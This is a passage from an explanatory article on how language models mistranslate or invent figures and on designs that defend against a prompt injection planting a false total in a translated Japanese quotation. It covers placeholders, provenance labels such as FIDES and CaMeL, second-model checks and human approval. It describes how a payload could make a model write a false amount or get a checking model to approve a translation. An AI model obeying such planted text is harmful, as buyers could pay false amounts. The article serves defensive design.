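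Both studies also tested automatic correction of the numbers, with opposite results. Tang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to pick out each pair of numbers, then used code to convert both and replace the wrong one. This raised accuracy on large units to between 93% and 96% for three models, including BLOOMZ. Kaye used search patterns to extract the numbers and dates, and average accuracy fell from 50.3% to 26.9%. A program that pairs the wrong numbers adds new errors to the text, so flagging a mismatch seems wiser than overwriting it.

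No comparable test of number translation seems to exist for the leading models of late 2026. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent on its translation models, covers translation errors more broadly. AI judges found at least one accuracy problem in 56.0% of 5,000 translations by the company's previous model, and omissions or additions in 21.2%. Tencent claims that the new model reduces omissions and additions by 74%, which would leave them in about 5.5% of translations. The report does not count wrong numbers separately, but any omission that includes a figure would appear in S − T.

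Overall quality scores won't reveal these errors. Raunak and colleagues compared two German translations of advice to stay six feet apart, one with six feet and one with six metres. COMET, a widely used automatic measure, gave the six-metre version the higher score. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), a change to the prompt cut misplaced Indian-script digits from 1,012 to 607, while the average quality score rose only from 96.0 to 96.1.

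Summaries can contain invented figures as well as mistranslated ones. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) asked three versions of Mistral-7B to summarise 240 financial texts. The original model invented an amount of money in 5.4% of summaries. After extra training on financial writing, it did so in 82.5%, and after further training on financial questions and arithmetic, in 90.8% (98% in the paper's abstract). Some invented amounts, such as 3.3 billion dollars, recurred in summaries of unrelated texts.

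Mistral-7B is small and old, and the researchers did the extra training themselves, so these rates are weak evidence about current assistants. But they show that a model can become more fluent in financial language while inventing more figures. Comparing the output with the source would catch most of the invented figures, especially where the source contains no amounts. It would miss a false claim without a number, such as a statement that the company's debt was stable.

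### What a mismatch can tell the buyer

Since models make these errors on their own, a mismatch shows that a figure is wrong or that the program misread it, but not that anyone attacked the document. Suppose 1% of translated quotations contain an ordinary number error and one in 10,000 contains a figure changed by an attack. A program that caught them all would find about 100 ordinary errors for each attack. Nobody has measured either rate for quotations, but ordinary errors are likely to be far more common than attacks.

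The kind of error is a weak clue to whether an injection changed the number. If 700万円 became ¥700,000 or ¥70,000,000, the model probably converted the unit wrongly, as Llama 3.1 8B did when it turned 100 billion dollars into 10 billion. A change to ¥9,000,000 is not a unit error, but models also change single digits for no clear reason, as with the watch that cost 361 yuan.

A better test is to search the file for the false figure. The program can normalise every number in the extracted text and look for 9,000,000 and for 2,000,000, the difference between the two totals. If either turns up in text that isn't visible on the page, or in a sentence unrelated to the goods, someone may well have planted it. If neither turns up, an ordinary error is more likely, although a payload could have described the change without naming an amount.

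## Designs that keep the model from rewriting numbers

Comparing numbers catches a false total only after the model has written it. Developers can also build a translation tool in which ordinary code copies the figures from the document or a database, and the model writes only the words around them.

This would help even without an attacker, because better prompts don't reliably stop models from getting large units wrong. When Tang and colleagues put the conversion rules in the prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy on these units rose by only about 2.5 percentage points, both from Chinese to English and from English to Chinese.

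### A marker in place of each number

A placeholder is a marker that stands in for a number while the model works. *Context-Dependent Word Representation for Neural Machine Translation* used placeholders as early as 2016, replacing each run of digits with a marker numbered by its position in the source. Suppose the Japanese supplier had written the last two lines of the quotation as one sentence. The tool would process it in four steps.

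1. Code finds each quantity, replaces it with a marker, and stores the value and unit in a list that the model can't see.
2. The model translates the sentence with the markers in it.
3. Code checks that every marker appears exactly once in the translation.
4. Code replaces each marker with its stored value, in the format of the target language.

| Stage | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 合計は700万円、手付金はその30%の¥2,100,000です。 |
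| With markers | 合計はNUM1、手付金はそのNUM2のNUM3です。 |
| Translation | The total is NUM1 and the deposit is NUM2 of that, NUM3. |
| Restored | The total is ¥7,000,000 and the deposit is 30% of that, ¥2,100,000. |

The model never receives 700万円, so it can't convert the amount wrongly. If it follows an injected instruction and writes ¥9,000,000 in place of NUM1, the marker is missing and the tool rejects the sentence. Some errors still get past the third step.

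| Model's output | Each marker once? | What the buyer reads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The total is NUM3 and the deposit is NUM2 of that, NUM1. | Yes | The total and deposit have changed places |
| The total is now ¥9,000,000 instead of NUM1, and the deposit is NUM2 of that, NUM3. | Yes | A false total |
| The total is NUM1 before tax, and the deposit is NUM2 of that, NUM3. | Yes | The right total with an invented condition |

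The tool can catch the second error by also checking the translation for digits and number words. There should be none, apart from harmless phrases such as "one of the parties", because code has replaced every number in the source with a marker. This check can miss an attack if the payload is in visible text, because code may turn the payload's nine million into a marker too. The model could then put that marker where the total belongs and mention the true total somewhere else.

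Exchanged markers need a different check. An arithmetic check would catch the exchange in the first example, because 30% of ¥2,100,000 is not ¥7,000,000. For a table, the tool can avoid the problem by keeping the figures in code and sending the model only the labels, one at a time, so that the model doesn't read the planted sentence. The model translates 合計 as "Total", and the code puts the word next to ¥7,000,000.

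### Grammar and number formats

Hiding a number also hides information that the model needs for grammar. Japanese nouns usually have the same form in the singular and plural, so a model translating into English with only a marker has to guess between "unit" and "units". Russian is harder because the noun takes one form after 1, another after 2 to 4 and a third after 5. *Modeling Target-side Inflection in Placeholder Translation* (2021) notes that a single marker loses information about the original word, which led researchers to use different markers for different types of word. For numbers, code could add "singular" or "plural" to the marker without revealing the value.

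The last step, restoring the values, can also go wrong. *SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2016), which describes a commercial system with number markers, warns that the right way to restore a value depends on the language pair, even for ordinary digits. In Kaye's test of automatic correction, Qwen3-4B's score for numbers almost halved, to 49.4%, when translating into German. Correct values in the wrong format would score about 50%, so the formatting step may have caused the drop.

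### How often markers survive and what they cost

Modern translation models usually keep markers intact. Graehl (2026), in *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed*, used markers for personal details when translating training data for a program that finds such details. TranslateGemma-27B translated 69,480 texts into eight languages. After code repaired damaged markers, 98.3% of the translations passed automatic checks of structure and quality. A second model retried the failures and raised the share to 99.8%.

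Even these rates would cause some trouble in a long document. If failures are independent and each text has a 1.7% chance of failing, a document made up of ten texts has about a 16% chance of at least one failure, or about 2% after the retry.

More complicated markers survive less often. In a separate test on clinical texts, each marker had a name, a number and an attached value, and TranslateGemma-12B returned only 31 of 124 outputs in the right form. Code could recover another 19, all in Turkish, because the model had translated the marker's name but kept its number, so a tool should match markers by number. Graehl also warns that a well-formed marker doesn't guarantee the right meaning. In a small pilot, a model asked to supply local replacements for place names kept every marker intact but put cities where counties belonged.

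Other types of model may drop more markers. *Length-Adaptive Decoding for Masked Diffusion Machine Translation* (2026) tested a model that sets the length of its output before filling it in. From English to Chinese, the model kept only 66.9% of the markers already in the test texts, because the length it set was often too short. A better method of choosing the length raised this to 89.1%. A tool that relied on this model without counting the markers would regularly lose figures.

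Markers can also make the rest of the translation worse. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Machine Translation at the Inference Stage*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced sensitive details with markers before sending text to an online service, then restored them on the user's computer. They measured quality with SacreBLEU, a standardised version of BLEU. The table gives the scores for Chinese-to-English translation.

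| Test texts | No markers | Markers for people, places and organisations | Markers for times and quantities too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General texts, 2018 | 22.8 | 21.4 | 20.8 |
| General texts, 2020 | 27.0 | 25.6 | 25.2 |
| Financial texts | 47.4 | 46.8 | 45.9 |

With all five types, the loss was 1.1 to 2.0 points across both translation directions, of which times and quantities accounted for 0.4 to 1.1 points. Part of the loss may come from the phrase table that Shao and colleagues used to translate the hidden details, rather than from the markers. They trained their model on text with markers. A version without this training, which replaced each detail with another of the same type, lost 3.0 to 3.9 points.

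*Localizing Open-Ontology QA Semantic Parsers in a Day Using Machine Translation* (2020) also found that markers tended to lower quality in Google's translation system, and attributed this to lost context. But *Toward a full-scale neural machine translation in production* (2017), which describes Booking.com's system, reports a dramatic improvement in sentences whose names, distances or times the model had mishandled. Markers probably help most when a model copies such details poorly, and do more harm than good when it copies them well. The systems in these studies are too old or too small to show how much quality a leading 2026 model would lose with markers.

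Markers work less well for summaries than for translations. A summary can leave out a figure for good reasons, so code can't require every marker to appear. A model that sees only NUM1 and NUM2 also can't tell whether sales rose or fell.

### Figures from structured data

Some documents come with figures that software can read directly. Many regulators require companies to file their accounts in XBRL, a format that attaches a label, a unit and a period to each figure. Electronic invoices store the total, the tax and the amount due in separate named fields, and a company's purchasing database does the same for its orders.

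When data is stored in named fields, the model can write a sentence that contains a field's name, and code fills in the value. A sentence planted in an invoice's notes can't change the stored amount due, but it could still make the model choose the wrong field, such as the total before tax. For routine documents, developers can prevent this by fixing the sentence and its fields in advance and using the model only for free text.

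Code has to read the whole record, because an XBRL figure shown as 7 on the page may have a tag that puts it in millions. Some electronic invoices combine a PDF for people with a data file for software. An attacker could change only the data file and leave the PDF looking correct, so the tool should compare the two before anyone pays.

The Japanese quotation has no such record. The buyer could ask the supplier for one, or confirm the total once and enter it in his own purchasing system. Later translations, summaries and payments could take the figure from there.

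### Labels that follow a value

An agent that pays invoices needs a rule about which sources may set an amount. Software can enforce this rule using provenance labels, but the labels have to stay outside the model because Choi and colleagues showed that a model can mistake an outsider's text for trusted information.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels data as trusted or untrusted. A value derived from several others is untrusted if any of them is. Suppose the buyer asks an agent with FIDES to pay the deposit on the quotation.

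1. Software opens the file, labels its contents untrusted and stores them in a variable. The planning model, which chooses the agent's next action, sees only the variable's name.
2. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the file and extracts the deposit. Software can restrict its answer to a fixed form, such as a whole number of yen. The answer keeps the untrusted label.
3. The planning model asks the payment tool to pay this amount.
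4. A program checks the labels against a policy before the payment goes through.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains that the policy for such actions has two conditions. The decision to act must not depend on untrusted data, and neither may any value the policy protects, such as the amount or the recipient. The deposit amount came from an untrusted file, so the program blocks the payment or asks a person. If the agent took the amount from the buyer's order record, the payment would go through.

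The program checks only labels, so the language of the payload makes no difference. The fixed form in the second step is weaker protection because, although it stops the second model from passing on an instruction, it still accepts a false deposit that is a whole number of yen.

CaMeL also labels values, but according to Kolluri and colleagues, its plan can't depend on anything the agent reads while carrying it out. FIDES is less strict and lets the planning model open a variable when it needs the contents to decide what to do, but treats everything the model decides afterwards as untrusted.

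FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. Some attacks succeeded when the policy checks were switched off, so hiding the text in variables was not enough on its own. Most of AgentDojo's attacks give the agent a new task, so the result is weaker evidence about false amounts. The task-tampering benchmark from Zhang and colleagues is closer to the buyer's problem. In that benchmark, CaMeL did well against attacks but left most ordinary tasks unfinished.

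These policies control what an agent does, not what a person reads. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such systems, points out that a web page may be safe to summarise but unsafe to use for deciding who receives an email. A translated quotation only appears on a screen, so FIDES could block a false payment and still let the buyer read a false total. To help the buyer, the tool would have to show where each figure came from.

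### Why a permitted source can still be wrong

A label shows where a value came from, not whether it is true. If the supplier's own invoice record says ¥9,000,000 because of a typing error or fraud, the amount still comes from a permitted source, so the payment goes through. Zhang and colleagues note that detecting a false claim like this usually requires independent evidence. For the buyer, that evidence could be the signed order or an earlier quotation.

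A source can also have authority over one matter but not another. A supplier can set its own prices, but not the amount the buyer's company may spend without a second signature. A single "trusted supplier" label would apply equally to the supplier's statements about both.

Labelling whole files creates a similar problem. If a rival added a sentence to the quotation before it arrived, that sentence would have the same label as the supplier's own words. A digital signature from the supplier would reveal a change made after signing, and labelling each field separately would keep a note from replacing the total. Garby (2026) warns in *The LLMbda Calculus* that tracking labels is easy to get wrong at the system's boundaries, and that deliberate exceptions to the rules are hard to audit.

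### Checks by a second model

A company that can't redesign its translation tool can have a second model check the result. How well the check works depends mainly on what the second model reads.

| Check | What the checker reads | Can the payload reach it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second translation by a general model | The whole file | Yes |
| Second translation by a translation-only system | The whole file | Yes, but the system is less likely to obey |
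| Back-translation into Japanese | The English version | Only if the English version contains it |
| Model that compares the two texts | The file and the English version | Yes |
| Model that matches labels and numbers | A short extracted list | Only through a label or a planted number |

A second system can translate the same document, and code then compares the figures in the two English versions and flags any difference. This works well if the two systems make different mistakes. Suppose a payload makes each system output a false total on 10% of documents. If the failures are independent, both will output it on only 1%. If both systems run the same model, they will tend to fail on the same documents, and the rate could be close to 10%. Using another company's model may not help enough, since a believable false update could work on both.

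A translation-only system is more independent, because it is less likely to obey a direct instruction in the file. But it can still convert units wrongly, so a difference between the two versions doesn't show which one is right.

In back-translation, another model translates the finished English text back into Japanese. If the first model obeyed the payload and left it out of the English, the second model never receives it and should turn ¥9,000,000 into 900万円, which doesn't match the original. For numbers, this adds little to comparing the original and translated figures directly in code. It can also miss an error that the second translation reverses. A system that confuses 億 (a hundred million) with a billion would turn 1億円 into ¥1 billion and then back into 1億円, which matches the original.

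Back-translation is more useful for the words around the numbers, because it could reveal that "excluding tax" has become "including tax". But the buyer can't read Japanese, so he needs another model or a person to compare the back-translation with the original.

A model that compares the two texts directly can catch swapped labels and missing conditions that simple code does not detect. But it also reads the planted sentence, so it might obey a command to approve the translation, or accept a false update as the reason the English total differs from the one in the table. The company should not treat the model's approval as proof that the figures are right.

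The safest version gives the checking model only a list of labels and numbers, such as 合計, 700万円, "Total" and ¥9,000,000. Code can build the list from the visible table and leave out notes and long labels, which could contain a payload. The model then checks only whether 合計 means "total", and code compares the amounts.

### Where a person should look

People can't check every number, and Costa and colleagues warn that constant requests for approval wear them down. Kolluri and colleagues suggest asking a person to vouch for a piece of data once instead of approving each action based on it. For an email with ten tasks, the person answers one question instead of ten. Their agent needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions than earlier designs. But they assumed the person would approve every request, so the experiment doesn't show whether people notice a false figure.

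The buyer should approve individual figures rather than the whole document, because approving the document would include the planted sentence, which he can't read. The approval screen should show the exact amount the payment software will send, next to an image of the matching row on the original page. With a note that 万 means ten thousand, he can compare 700万円 with ¥7,000,000 in a few seconds. An English summary written by the same model can't replace the image, since it may repeat the false total.

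The figures to check are those someone is about to act on. These are the amount, currency and account number before a payment; the price, quantities, dates and penalties before a signature; and the dose, its unit and how often to take it before anyone takes a medicine. With medicines, the words next to the number matter too. In Japanese, 1回2錠 means two tablets each time and 1日2錠 means two a day. A pharmacist or doctor who reads the language should compare dosage instructions like these with the original page.
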